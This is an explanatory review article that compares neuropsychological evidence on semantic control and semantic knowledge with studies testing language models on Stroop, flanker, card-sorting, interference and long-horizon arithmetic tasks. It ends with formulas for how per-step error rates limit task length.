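# Executive control and semantic knowledge as sources of language-model failure, and the case for neurosymbolic hybrids

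## What does it mean to separate executive control from semantic knowledge?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. There are two common explanations for why one gives a wrong answer. The model may have the knowledge it needs but fail to apply a rule to it, which is a failure of executive control. Or the knowledge may be missing, inaccessible or muddled, which is a failure of semantic knowledge. Both terms come from the study of brain damage, where psychologists have for decades distinguished people who have lost knowledge from people who can no longer control how they use it.

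A model asked for the capitals, never the largest cities, of Turkey, Brazil and Australia in alphabetical order might answer "Ankara, Brasília, Sydney". The last entry should be Canberra. The model may not have stored the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, in which case following the instruction more carefully would not have helped. Or it may have stored that fact but broken the rule because "Australia" and "Sydney" appear together so often in ordinary text. The wrong answer would be the same in both cases. The two correct answers don't show which explanation is right, because Australia's association with Sydney may simply be stronger than Turkey's with Istanbul or Brazil's with São Paulo.

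The right fix depends on which explanation is true. If the model doesn't know that Canberra is the capital, it needs more training or a way to look the name up. If it lost track of the rule "capitals only", one popular proposal is a neurosymbolic hybrid, which joins a neural network to a component that manipulates explicit symbols by fixed rules. That component would always keep the rule, but it couldn't answer "Canberra" unless something supplied the name.

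### Terms

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic training. The network predicts a token from the ones before it. The training procedure then compares the prediction with the actual next token and uses the error to adjust the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. Anything a model has learned about Canberra is stored in those parameters. Information about Canberra can also come from the prompt, the text that a user or a program supplies.

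Attention is the operation the network uses to weigh earlier tokens as it computes the next one. It shares a name with human attention, but it is arithmetic, and a model can use it extensively and still drift from its instructions. Many recent models also generate intermediate text, here called "thinking", before the final answer.

A solver is a program that derives the consequences of formal statements by fixed rules. It cannot process the request about capitals in ordinary language, so the request must first be translated into statements the solver can run. This translation is called formalisation.

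Executive control means keeping to a goal, suppressing habitual responses and switching rules when the task requires it. It differs from execution, which means carrying out known steps correctly, such as putting three names in alphabetical order. Symbolic computation is one very reliable way of executing steps. A pocket calculator, for example, executes almost perfectly but has no executive control, because a person decides what to calculate and which buttons to press.

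Semantic knowledge is what a system has stored about facts, word meanings and concepts. To study executive control separately, psychologists use tasks in which a habit can conflict with the correct response. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word and name the colour of its ink. A trial is congruent if reading the word would give the right answer, as with "red" in red ink, and incongruent if it would give the wrong one, as with "red" in green ink. Questions about capitals can be classified the same way when the habit is to name a country's largest city. France is congruent because Paris is both its largest city and its capital, while Australia is incongruent because its largest city is Sydney and its capital is Canberra.

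### Stored concepts and the processes that select among them

The controlled semantic cognition framework is the fullest account of how control and knowledge work together in people. Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues set it out in *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (2017), drawing together about a decade of work on patients, brain imaging and computer simulation. It proposes two brain networks that interact but are largely separate.

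One brain network stores concepts. Areas spread across the brain record how things look, sound, move and feel, and what people call them. A hub in the anterior temporal lobes, at the front of the temporal lobe on each side of the brain, ties these records together. The hub also captures similarities that no single sense reveals. For example, people treat a stork and a robin as the same kind of thing even though they differ in shape, size, colour and movement.

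The other network controls which parts of a concept become active. Lambon Ralph and colleagues give the example of someone making a cheese and chutney sandwich with one knife, using it to open a packet, cut bread, spread butter and scoop chutney. Cutting is the property people list first for a knife, but much of the job depends on other properties, and scooping requires using the knife as a spoon. Familiar tasks need little control because the relevant knowledge comes to mind unaided. Tasks need more control when they depend on a weak association or when a strong one interferes.

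The reason for having two networks is that a concept has to stay the same across situations, while different tasks call for different parts of it. A person who learns that birds lay eggs can apply this to canaries, but spotting a canary calls for its colour, and catching one calls for the way it moves. In the simulations that Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe, a hub with no direct connection to the current task learned stable concepts, and a separate layer combined them with the task. Models that mixed task and concept in a single hub did not learn such context-free structure. The control part of these simulations is also made of neural units, so the framework does not directly support the idea that control needs symbols.

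### Patients who fail the same tests for different reasons

The main evidence comes from two disorders. Semantic dementia gradually destroys tissue in the anterior temporal lobes and, with it, knowledge of what things are, while reasoning and day-to-day memory hold up well until late in the disease. Semantic aphasia follows a left-hemisphere stroke, usually in frontal or temporoparietal regions, and impairs understanding of both words and pictures, but the stroke normally spares the anterior temporal hub.

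Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2006), in *Semantic impairment in stroke aphasia versus semantic dementia*, gave the same tests to ten patients with each condition. A core set of 64 animals and objects recurred across the tasks. Patients named pictures, matched spoken names to pictures, and took the camel and cactus test, in which they decided whether a camel goes with a cactus, a tree, a sunflower or a rose. The two groups scored about equally badly. Only two differences across the semantic tests were statistically significant. The stroke patients were worse at listing words that begin with a given letter, and the dementia patients were worse at matching sounds to pictures. From the total scores alone, one would have concluded that both groups had the same problem.

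The two groups differed in their pattern of errors. In semantic dementia, failure on an item in one task (naming a zebra, for example) usually predicted failure on it in the others (such as pointing to the zebra), as expected if the concept is lost. In the stroke group, success with an item in one task did little to predict success with it in a different type of task. Group scores showed the same difference. Of 16 correlations between tests of association and tests of matching, 15 were highly significant in the dementia group, while in the stroke group none reached that level and only one came close.

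The stroke patients did, however, fail the same items in the picture and word versions of the camel and cactus test. This consistency counts against an older distinction between lost storage and faulty access, under which access failures should vary more or less at random. Jefferies and Lambon Ralph concluded that tasks differed in how much control they required, and that two versions of one test require about the same amount.

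Familiarity also affected the two groups differently. Dementia patients did better with the 20 most familiar items than with the 20 least familiar on every task, presumably because often-used concepts are more robust and so survive longer. The stroke patients showed no such effect. They named about a third of the pictures correctly whether the items were familiar or not.

Stroke and dementia patients also respond differently to cues. When a patient could not name a picture, the examiner supplied the first sounds of the word. Every stroke patient improved significantly, most of them by a lot, so they must still have had the names they could not produce unaided. The hints did not help the dementia patients, but that result rests on just three people, whom the researchers recruited separately because the original ten had no data on the test. Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe a version of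 the effect in which the cue can also mislead. Shown a tiger, patients of both kinds will probably fail to name it. Stroke patients often say "tiger" when given the sound "t" and "lion" when given "l", while dementia patients say nothing in either case.

Finally, on general executive tests, the stroke group's combined score for reasoning and card sorting correlated with picture naming at 0.55 and with word–picture matching at 0.57. With ten patients, this is suggestive at best. The dementia group showed no significant correlation, but nine of its ten members scored above the 90th percentile on the reasoning test, so their scores varied too little for a correlation to be likely. The high scores are better evidence, because they show that people who had lost a great deal of knowledge could still reason well.

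*Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (Rogers, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) followed this up with 15 semantic dementia patients and ten semantic aphasia patients. The ten were the same stroke patients as in 2006, so their results extend the earlier study but do not independently replicate it. In one task, people listed as many members of a category as they could in a minute. About 5% of the dementia patients' responses were wrong, compared with 3% for healthy people. The stroke patients got 35% wrong in broad categories and 44% in narrow ones. One of them, asked for birds, answered "parrot, monkey, koala, cat, dog", in which each word is plausibly related to the one before it but only the first is a bird.

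The same study makes familiarity a less dependable sign of lost knowledge than it had seemed. When Rogers and colleagues asked for specific names, such as the kind of cheese or big cat, familiarity now helped the stroke patients as much as the dementia patients. In a picture-sorting task, it had no effect on either group. The proposed reason is that everyday names such as "bird" have several competing meanings, which cancels the usual advantage of a common word, while specific names have fewer. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a familiarity effect cannot identify lost knowledge until one knows what else the task demands.

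### Starting from the executive side

All of those stroke patients entered the research because they failed semantic tests. If their trouble lies in control, people selected for poor executive function should show the same pattern. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* (Thompson, Almaghyuli and colleagues, 2018) tested this in 12 patients with executive impairment from head injuries, oxygen loss and other causes, comparing them with 24 semantic aphasia patients and existing data on semantic dementia.

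The resemblance was close. The task in one test was to identify a synonym for each of 48 common and 48 rare words. The table gives the average number correct.

| Group | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| Executive impairment | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| Semantic aphasia | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| Semantic dementia | 23.5 | 37.9 |

Only the dementia patients' performance depended on how common the word was. In the camel and cactus test, wrong options that were hard to reject lowered scores in the executive and stroke groups but made no difference in the dementia group. Patients in the executive and stroke groups also had trouble with the less usual meaning of an ambiguous word, such as when they had to match "pen" with "pig". They did better when given a sentence that pointed to the right meaning. Across these two groups, patients with worse executive scores also had worse semantic scores.

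There are exceptions. Misleading sentences clearly harmed the stroke patients, but the effect in the executive group was not significant, although the paper's abstract lists it among the strong effects. The executive patients also showed a familiarity effect on a test with environmental sounds. The group was mixed, too. One of the 12 had lost part of the left temporal lobe and named 21 of 64 pictures, while the others each named at least 49.

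The frontal variant of frontotemporal dementia poses a harder problem. Rogers and colleagues point out that patients with it often do well on most semantic tests despite clear executive deficits, so weak executive function does not always come with semantic failure. This may be partly because many semantic tests need little control, and a control deficit can go unnoticed unless a task includes a strong wrong answer. Thompson's patients with executive deficits averaged 60.7 out of 64 on word–picture matching, three points below healthy people, but 51.4 on the word version of the camel and cactus test, almost ten points below.

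### Double dissociation and its limits

Comparisons of this kind rely on a standard pattern of evidence called a double dissociation, in which one patient passes task A and fails task B, and another passes B and fails A. The first patient alone wouldn't show that the tasks depend on different processes, because B might just be harder. The second patient makes that explanation unlikely, so together the two cases suggest that the tasks depend on at least partly different processes.

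Many specialists accept that patients with semantic aphasia and patients with semantic dementia show a double dissociation. *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024) reports the work of 52 scholars who tried to agree on their field's vocabulary. All of them endorsed defining semantic control as the "executive control processes that regulate the activation and deployment of semantic knowledge", with an average confidence of 81 out of 100. The accompanying text describes the double dissociation as established.

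However, the evidence for this separation is more direct on one side than the other. The dementia patients have poor knowledge but score well on executive tests. Showing the reverse directly would require patients with poor control to score well on a test of knowledge alone, but every test of knowledge also requires some control. Even pointing to the right picture requires ignoring the wrong ones. The evidence that the stroke patients still have their knowledge is therefore good but indirect. It comes from how they respond to cues and how their failures change with the task.

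The two systems also affect each other. Rogers and colleagues argue that damage to control makes activity throughout the semantic network noisy, and that this noise blurs the difference between similar concepts in much the same way as damage to the concepts themselves. A patient who has lost no knowledge can therefore show some signs of having lost it. They add that psychology took the sharp distinction between storage and retrieval from the digital computer. That distinction is much harder to draw in a network, such as a language model, where the same connections store knowledge and retrieve it.

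Strokes are large, and Reilly and colleagues warn that a single one can damage unrelated neighbouring systems. They also report that the brain regions for semantic control only partly overlap with those that respond to difficult tasks in general. "Executive control" may therefore cover several abilities that usually fail together, and a low score on one executive test need not predict trouble with meaning.

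### Form, use and the place of semantics

Mahowald and colleagues proposed a different division for language models. They separate formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and regularities of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. This division is also based on neurological evidence. The brain's language network responds when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

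The argument is that predicting words teaches a model linguistic form first and most reliably. Mahowald and colleagues judged models up to GPT-4 to be near human level in the form of English but inconsistent in its use. For example, models were sensitive to the form of the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax had improved, they could fail to infer that the semantics had improved too. The judgment about use is already dated, since models now reason far better than they did in early 2024, but the distinction between form and use does not depend on it.

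Semantics falls on both sides of that division. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and the way sentences combine them, as formal competence. They count general conceptual knowledge, the kind that lets a person make sense of a picture, as functional competence. The patient studies use "semantic" mainly in the conceptual sense, but semantic knowledge as defined above covers both senses.

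Functional competence includes formal reasoning as well as world knowledge, so the Sydney answer is a functional failure whether the model lacks the fact or has the fact but loses track of the rule. The distinction between formal and functional competence explains why fluent prose is no evidence that the content is right, but it doesn't show which repair the model needs.

### The stages of an answer

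That requires dividing the task further. To answer the question about capitals, a model needs the fact stored in its parameters (encoding) and has to produce it when the question calls for it (recall). It also has to follow the relevant rule, suppress the habitual answer, and carry out the remaining steps. Each stage can fail while the others work.

| Stage | How it could fail in the example | Type of failure |
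|---|---|---|
| Fact stored | Nothing in the parameters links Canberra with "capital of Australia" | Knowledge |
| Fact recalled | The link exists, but this question does not bring it out | Disputed |
| Relevant rule selected | The model treats the request as one for well-known cities | Control |
| Habit suppressed | The rule and Canberra are both available, and Sydney still wins | Control |
| Steps executed | The names are right and the order is wrong: "Ankara, Canberra, Brasília" | Execution |

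Under the knowledge explanation, failures come from the problems in the first two rows, and also from facts or concepts that a model has stored in forms that contradict one another. Under the control explanation, they come from the problems in the third and fourth rows.

Recall is disputed because the two research traditions distinguish control from knowledge differently. A stroke patient who says "tiger" after hearing "t" is considered to have intact knowledge but poor control. Someone who studies language models might describe the same behaviour as inaccessible knowledge, and try to fix it by changing how the model learns the fact in training. Both descriptions can be true of one error. To help tell them apart, researchers could test whether recall fails mainly when a strong competitor is present, as Sydney is here, or just as often without one.

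Errors in execution are failures of neither executive control nor semantic knowledge. A model can know every capital, keep track of the rule, avoid giving Sydney as Australia's capital, and still get the alphabetical order wrong. Solvers are best at this stage, which accounts for much of the appeal of hybrids. But a solver sorts whatever names it receives. If the formalisation lists Ankara, Brasília and Sydney as capitals, the solver will put them in the correct order without correcting Sydney to Canberra.

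## Can language models override a habit and switch rules?

When a model answers a question about capital cities incorrectly, it is hard to tell whether its control failed or it lacked the fact. Psychologists avoid this problem by using tasks that need almost no knowledge. These tasks use colour names, single letters and simple shapes, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain a model's failure.

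### Three tests of control

The Stroop task measures how well someone can hold back a strong habit. Adults read words automatically, so they must resist saying "red" when asked to name the ink of the word "red" printed in green. People rarely fail outright, but the conflict slows them down and causes some extra errors, as *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) explains.

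In the flanker task, people respond to the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters on either side. They might press one button if the middle letter is X or C, and another if it is B or V. "X X C X X" is congruent because every letter is assigned to the same button. "B B C B B" is incongruent because the outer letters are assigned to the wrong one. The task measures how well people ignore distractions, and the pull towards the wrong answer comes from the row of letters itself rather than from a lifelong habit.

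The Wisconsin card sorting task measures rule switching. Suppose the card to sort shows two red stars, and the four piles show one red circle, three blue stars, two green squares and four yellow crosses. The card goes with the circle if the rule is colour, with the blue stars if it is shape, and with the squares if it is number. The examiner never states the rule and says only whether each choice was right. After a run of trials, the rule changes without warning. Someone who keeps sorting by the old rule makes a perseverative error. People also make other errors, such as abandoning a rule that still works.

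### Stroop lists of up to 40 words

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) posted the abstract of a Stroop study with their *Supplementary Materials* in January 2025, and PNAS Nexus published the full study, *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, in June 2026. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of word lists with one to 40 items and asked for either the words or the ink colours. Some lists contained only colour words that matched their ink, some only colour words that didn't, and some a mixture. Other lists contained only neutral office words or only strings of the letter X.

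On short lists, the models did roughly what people do. They read the words accurately and were a little worse at naming colours when the word and ink colour didn't match. On longer mismatched lists, their colour-naming accuracy dropped sharply. According to the journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that GPT-4o scored 22% with 20 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with 20 words and 24% with 40. People stay at around 95%, even in sessions that last up to an hour.

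Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports lower accuracy, with GPT-4o at 1% on lists of both 20 and 40 words and Claude at 10% on lists of 40. These figures probably describe a different condition from the 15% and 24%, which are for lists in which every word is mismatched. The press release separately reports accuracy near 0% for the mismatched words in mixed lists, and Dolan's figures fit that condition much better, although Dolan doesn't label them that way. If they do come from mixed lists, a fall "from 91% to 1%" compares two kinds of list, and the fair comparison for GPT-4o is 91% to 15%.

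The models also did very well on long lists of matching words, but that proves little, because a model that ignores the instruction and reads the words will get them all right. The strings of Xs are more informative because they contain no words to read. The models named their colours almost perfectly, so they could evidently identify the colours and keep their place in a list. They failed when a word conflicted with its ink colour, and went back to reading the words.

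In one conversation pictured in the press release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten mismatched words with no instructions. It identified the Stroop task and paired up the words and colours, but got only seven of the ten right. This is only one conversation, but it illustrates how a model can recognise a task without reliably doing it.

### From poor scores to a missing mechanism

Patel and colleagues conclude from this that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, are "fundamentally limited in their capacity for conflict resolution" (abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*).

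Patel and colleagues argue that an instruction to name colours is only a soft constraint on a language model. It can lower the weight that attention gives to the written words, but nothing in the network can shut them out altogether. Human executive control can suppress reading from the start and keep suppressing it as the list goes on. In their view, models have no such mechanism, and this becomes apparent with longer lists. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend building one into the architecture.

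The experiment supports the first half of this much better than the second. It shows that control failed but not why, because the researchers measured the models' answers and not how attention worked inside them. Two models with little practice at naming ink colours in long lists might have produced the same scores.

Patel concedes much of this. "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," he told Dolan, adding that with more training data they could probably handle longer lists reliably. But he argues that such a model would have learned a trick for one task, whereas people have a general form of control that doesn't depend on heavy training. That distinction is reasonable, but it is also a prediction that the study didn't test. Someone could test it by training a model on long Stroop lists and checking whether it also improved on other tasks with a tempting wrong answer. If it did,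 the case for a new component would be much weaker.

Patel also concedes that models which write and run code tend to solve the task perfectly. TechRadar notes that GPT-5 did so in its thinking mode. Patel considers this cheating, like a person blurring their vision so they can't read the words. He is right if the aim is to measure inhibition inside the network. But the user still gets the 40 ink colours they asked for, and the model had to choose a method that avoided the conflict. Patel's better point is that some models used code only some of the time. A tool that would remove the conflict doesn't help when the model fails to use it, and hybrids face this problem too.

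### The same conflict without images

The strings of X rule out simple colour blindness, but not every problem with images. A model might mix up a word's meaning with its ink colour when it converts the picture into numbers, before any instruction could separate them. A text version of the task removes that possibility.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In its Stroop task, a written label states a word's ink colour, and the model has to report the label and ignore the word. The human data came from an earlier study in which people did the ordinary task.

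| | Congruent trials | Incongruent trials | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.1 points |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 5.1 points |

On incongruent trials, the models answered with the distracting word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. So most of the models' errors were the kind that a control failure would produce, and the task involved no images.

The text version is a somewhat different test, though. The difficulty is still in selection, but the habit is different. A person naming the ink colour has to override the habit of reading the word, while a model that receives both the word and the colour as text has to pick the right one of two things it has read.

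Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, dropped the colours and studied proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts the recall of newer information. The model read a jumbled stream of values for 46 categories of words, with between three and 400 values per category, and had to report the last value of each. The task is like reading a patient's record that lists blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and giving the latest reading.

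Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Models usually erred by giving a value that a later one had replaced. When Wang and Sun kept input length constant and varied only the interference, accuracy still fell, so input length alone can't explain the result. Telling the models to forget or ignore earlier values barely helped. The order of the updates also mattered. When all the updates to one category came before the next category began, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some threshold and then collapsed.

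Wang and Sun's task is a good parallel to the long Stroop lists, since in both cases the right answer is available, the model has clear instructions, and competing answers accumulate. But the competing answers in Wang and Sun's task come from the prompt, whereas the habit of reading the word comes from training. Models' trouble with both tasks suggests that the difficulty is fairly general, though it doesn't show that the two failures have the same cause.

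Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models text and image versions of three tests, and the models did worse with images on all three. In one test, players search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they have already ruled out. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to the image, even though it contained no new information. A test that uses only images may therefore exaggerate a control problem, but this would not easily explain the text results.

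### Small models and old ones

Critics of the Stroop study objected to its choice of models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best available when Patel and colleagues posted their first results, but they were well out of date when the paper appeared. Anticipating this objection, the researchers had run a smaller test in September 2025 with three newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. According to TechRadar, they found only "slight" improvements. The retest answers the objection as it stood in 2025, but all three models are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

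Size seems to matter a lot, at least for single words. In *CogBattery*, the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more lost about nine points of accuracy on incongruent trials, compared with 37 points for the full set of models and five for people. Only three of the nine had a larger drop than people did. None of the nine used thinking, so intermediate text can't explain their smaller drop.

With only nine models tested, the average gap between large models and people could plausibly be anywhere from three points in the models' favour to 14 points against them. Hou and colleagues also found no reliable trend linking size to Stroop interference across all the models. Still, the large models' results weaken the claim that transformer attention is the obstacle. Large and small models use the same basic kind of attention, so if attention itself couldn't resolve the conflict, making the network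 bigger shouldn't have helped this much.

The result is consistent with the collapse on long lists, because each trial in *CogBattery* involves only one item. A large model might handle one conflict well and 40 badly. Wang and Sun found a similar pattern in their task, where larger models withstood more interference but still got worse as it grew. The amount of text a model could accept made no significant difference.

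Results on the flanker task are less encouraging for larger models. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 30 versions of the prompt. On incongruent rows, the models were right 40–60% of the time, compared with 93–96% for people. Even when the models answered correctly, they gave the correct answer a lower probability than on congruent rows, which suggests that the outer letters still affected them.

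*CogBattery* also found interference in a flanker task with arrows, where the 18 models that did better than chance on congruent trials lost 32 points more to the distractors than people did. Across all models, the average loss was only 12.5 points, compared with 5.9 for people, and the difference was too uncertain to count as reliable. That average hid most of the effect because it included models that couldn't do the task. A model that guesses on every trial does equally badly on congruent and incongruent trials, so it shows no interference.

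Thinking largely fixed the flanker problem. De Langis and colleagues compared two models with and without it:

| Model | Congruent | Incongruent | Incongruent, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 94% | 47% | 91% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 92% | 64% | 99% |

The models reached these scores by writing hundreds or thousands of tokens to find the middle letter of a short row, far more than such a simple task should need. They wrote just as much when every letter called for the same answer. Still, the network that failed without thinking had the same general design as the one that succeeded with it. The models could make up for much of what they lacked by writing out the steps, without a solver or any new component.

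### Finding a rule and letting it go

A model might fail at card sorting because it loses track of the feedback. De Langis and colleagues checked this by measuring memory first. All six models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people usually manage about seven. The models also did better than people at remembering items while checking sums or judging sentences. They were weaker when they had to rework what they remembered. Their accuracy at reversing 15 digits ranged from 0% to 83%, though most people can reverse only about five. When they had to compare each letter with the one two steps back, the models scored 68–89%, compared with 91% for people.

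The models sorted cards poorly despite their good memory. They saw 102 cards, and the rule changed every 10 to 15 turns. With instructions like those people receive, the six models got between 12% and 32% right, compared with about 77% for healthy adults and about 33% for picking one of the three rules at random on every card.

The type of error matters more here than the score. People make perseverative errors in about 12% of their responses and other errors in 9%. The models made perseverative errors in only 2–9% of responses and other errors in at least 60%. Most of the time, they hadn't settled on a rule, or had found one and then lost it, rather than getting stuck on an old one. This is a failure of control in the sense of keeping to a goal, but it is almost no evidence of whether models can abandon a habit, which is what people usually want the task to measure.

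De Langis and colleagues added instructions to keep the same rule after "correct" and try a different one after "incorrect", which helped some models. The largest Llama and Qwen models rose from just over 30% to about 50%, while the smallest Llama didn't improve. Thinking, which had worked well on the flanker task, helped little here. One Llama model with thinking did no better than the ordinary version, and a Qwen model of 8 billion parameters reached 53% at best. Some models were still thinking when they hit a limit of 30,000 tokens. The Qwen model wrote, "the feedback was correct. But maybe the rule changed?", although it had been instructed to keep a rule that was working.

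Newer models do far better. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on three tasks. The models did best on card sorting, where they could reason before each choice, and the top ones matched or exceeded people when the task was given in text. A model had to give five correct answers in a row to complete a rule, and its score for that rule was five divided by the number of guesses it needed.

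The human range comes from only 11 people, so "matched people" is a loose standard. Even so, these results make it very hard to argue that language models in general can't learn and switch sorting rules. The newer models combined larger size, better training and better thinking, so the results don't show which of these made the difference. Weaker models also failed differently from those de Langis and colleagues tested. In the image version, they made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they drifted away from it or returned to one that the feedback had already ruled out.

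In a more practical version of card sorting, the hidden rule is which of a model's tools work reliably. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested four models as agents, using software that let them call tools over many turns. The agents handled scheduling tasks with three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked reliably at any time, and at set points the reliable group changed without notice. The agents could learn which group was reliable only from whether their calls succeeded.

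Ye scored each agent on the share of its calls that went to the working group after each change, and multiplied the shares together. The most capable of the four models, gpt-5.5, scored very poorly on this measure even though it usually called the working tools, alongside others. When a group that had never worked before became the reliable one, gpt-5.5 sent that group only a quarter of its calls and still completed 87% of the turns. The smaller gemini-3.5-flash-lite completed 39%, mainly because it often didn't try the new group at all. Another model, deepseek-v4-pro, tended to settle on one group early and keep using it, whether or not it still worked.

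Ye then added an explicit policy: reuse the tool that worked most recently, and switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Score with the usual prompt | Score with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The samples are small, with 16 runs for each model under the usual prompt and eight under the policy, but gpt-5.5's jump from 0.14 to 0.86 is large and shows that it could switch. It had been hedging, which is sensible when tools fail without warning and nobody has said that extra calls are a problem. For gemini-3.5-flash-lite and mimo-v2.5, the failure looks more like one of control, because they were given the rule and mostly didn't follow it. Scores under the usual prompt alone would not have revealed this difference between them and gpt-5.5.

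### How far the human comparison goes

Claims that models have "deficits" often depend on rough comparisons with people. A person who hears a string of digits once has to remember it, but a model still has the digits in its prompt, so repeating 50 of them is closer to copying than to remembering. When Haznitrama and colleagues let people see a record of their earlier moves, as the models could, their average scores rose from 0.78 to 0.84 on the card-sorting task and from 0.90 to 0.98 on the box-searching task.

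Models are also hard to compare with people because their answers have no equivalent of reaction time. People do the flanker task in less than half a second, and researchers normally measure how much the distractors slow them down. With models, researchers rely on accuracy, which is the less sensitive measure in people. No people took the text versions in *CogBattery*, and Wang and Sun based their claim that human performance levels off under interference on earlier experiments with different materials. The exact gap between a model and a human norm is therefore uncertain.

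None of this undermines the main finding, which doesn't depend on comparing models with people. GPT-4o could name the colours of X's but failed to name the colours of words. The smaller Llama model scored 94% when the flanking letters agreed with the middle one and 47% when they didn't. Each model is compared with itself, and only the presence of a competing answer changed.

The step from a failed test to a general lack of executive control is harder to justify. Decades of evidence from people link these tasks to each other and to brain damage, but the links look weak in models. *CogBattery* includes a third control task, go/no-go, which requires responding to one colour and not to another. People responded on 21% of the trials where they shouldn't have. The nine largest models never did, although some of them still struggled with the Stroop and flanker tasks.

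Hou and colleagues tested the links directly by sorting the 13 tasks into the groups psychologists would use, such as working memory and cognitive control, and asking whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on the remaining one. The groups gave no reliable advantage, since about 15% of random groupings of the same sizes predicted at least as well. The method was probably sensitive enough to find a pattern, because in simulated data with groups about as distinct as they are in people, the psychologists' grouping beat at least 95% of the random ones in 97 out of 100 runs. A model's poor Stroop score is therefore little reason to expect trouble with a different control task, and improving performance on one may not help with the other.

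## Do models still fail when they are given the rules, the plan and the facts?

Card sorting requires a model to find the rule before following it. Researchers can remove that difficulty too, by giving the model a complete procedure and every fact it needs. Any remaining errors come from carrying out the steps (execution) or losing track of the instructions (control).

### Keeping a running total

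Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task of this kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

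The sequence of words is the plan, because it determines what to look up and when. The dictionary supplies the facts. Apart from knowing how to add, the model doesn't have to recall anything from its parameters or decide what to do next.

Seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters took the test without thinking before they answered. The five largest were almost perfect on the first turn, so they could do a single step. But errors soon accumulated. Even for the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fewer than half of the runs were still free of mistakes by turn 15.

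Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones. Extra knowledge was no use here, so this advantage did not come from storing more of it, which is how people often explain the advantage of large models.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models almost never failed when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, though less than in the full task. So the main difficulty was keeping the total up to date while also looking up the numbers.

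### How small error rates limit long tasks

A simple formula connects accuracy on one step with the length of task a model can finish. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability p. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and H steps right with probability p^H. To find the length at which the chance of a perfect run falls to some level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides:

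H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. With s = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Accuracy on each step | Steps before the chance of a perfect run falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 |

Once accuracy is high, a model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete a task ten times as long. On a test of single steps, that improvement would look trivial, such as a rise from 99% to 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that slow progress on short benchmarks can hide fast progress on long tasks.

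The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, that steps don't affect each other, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. The paper's experiment contradicts the first assumption, because accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. A model that got 99% of steps right throughout would have lasted 69 turns before half its runs contained an error, but none of the seven models lasted 15.

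Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data badly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a task, and that the model produces a wrong token only when the build-up crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q for how many ways the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

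accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The difference from the first formula is easiest to see if r is set so that both give 50% at 69 steps.

| Length of task | Constant error rate | Accumulating inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 69 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 138 steps | 25% | 16% |

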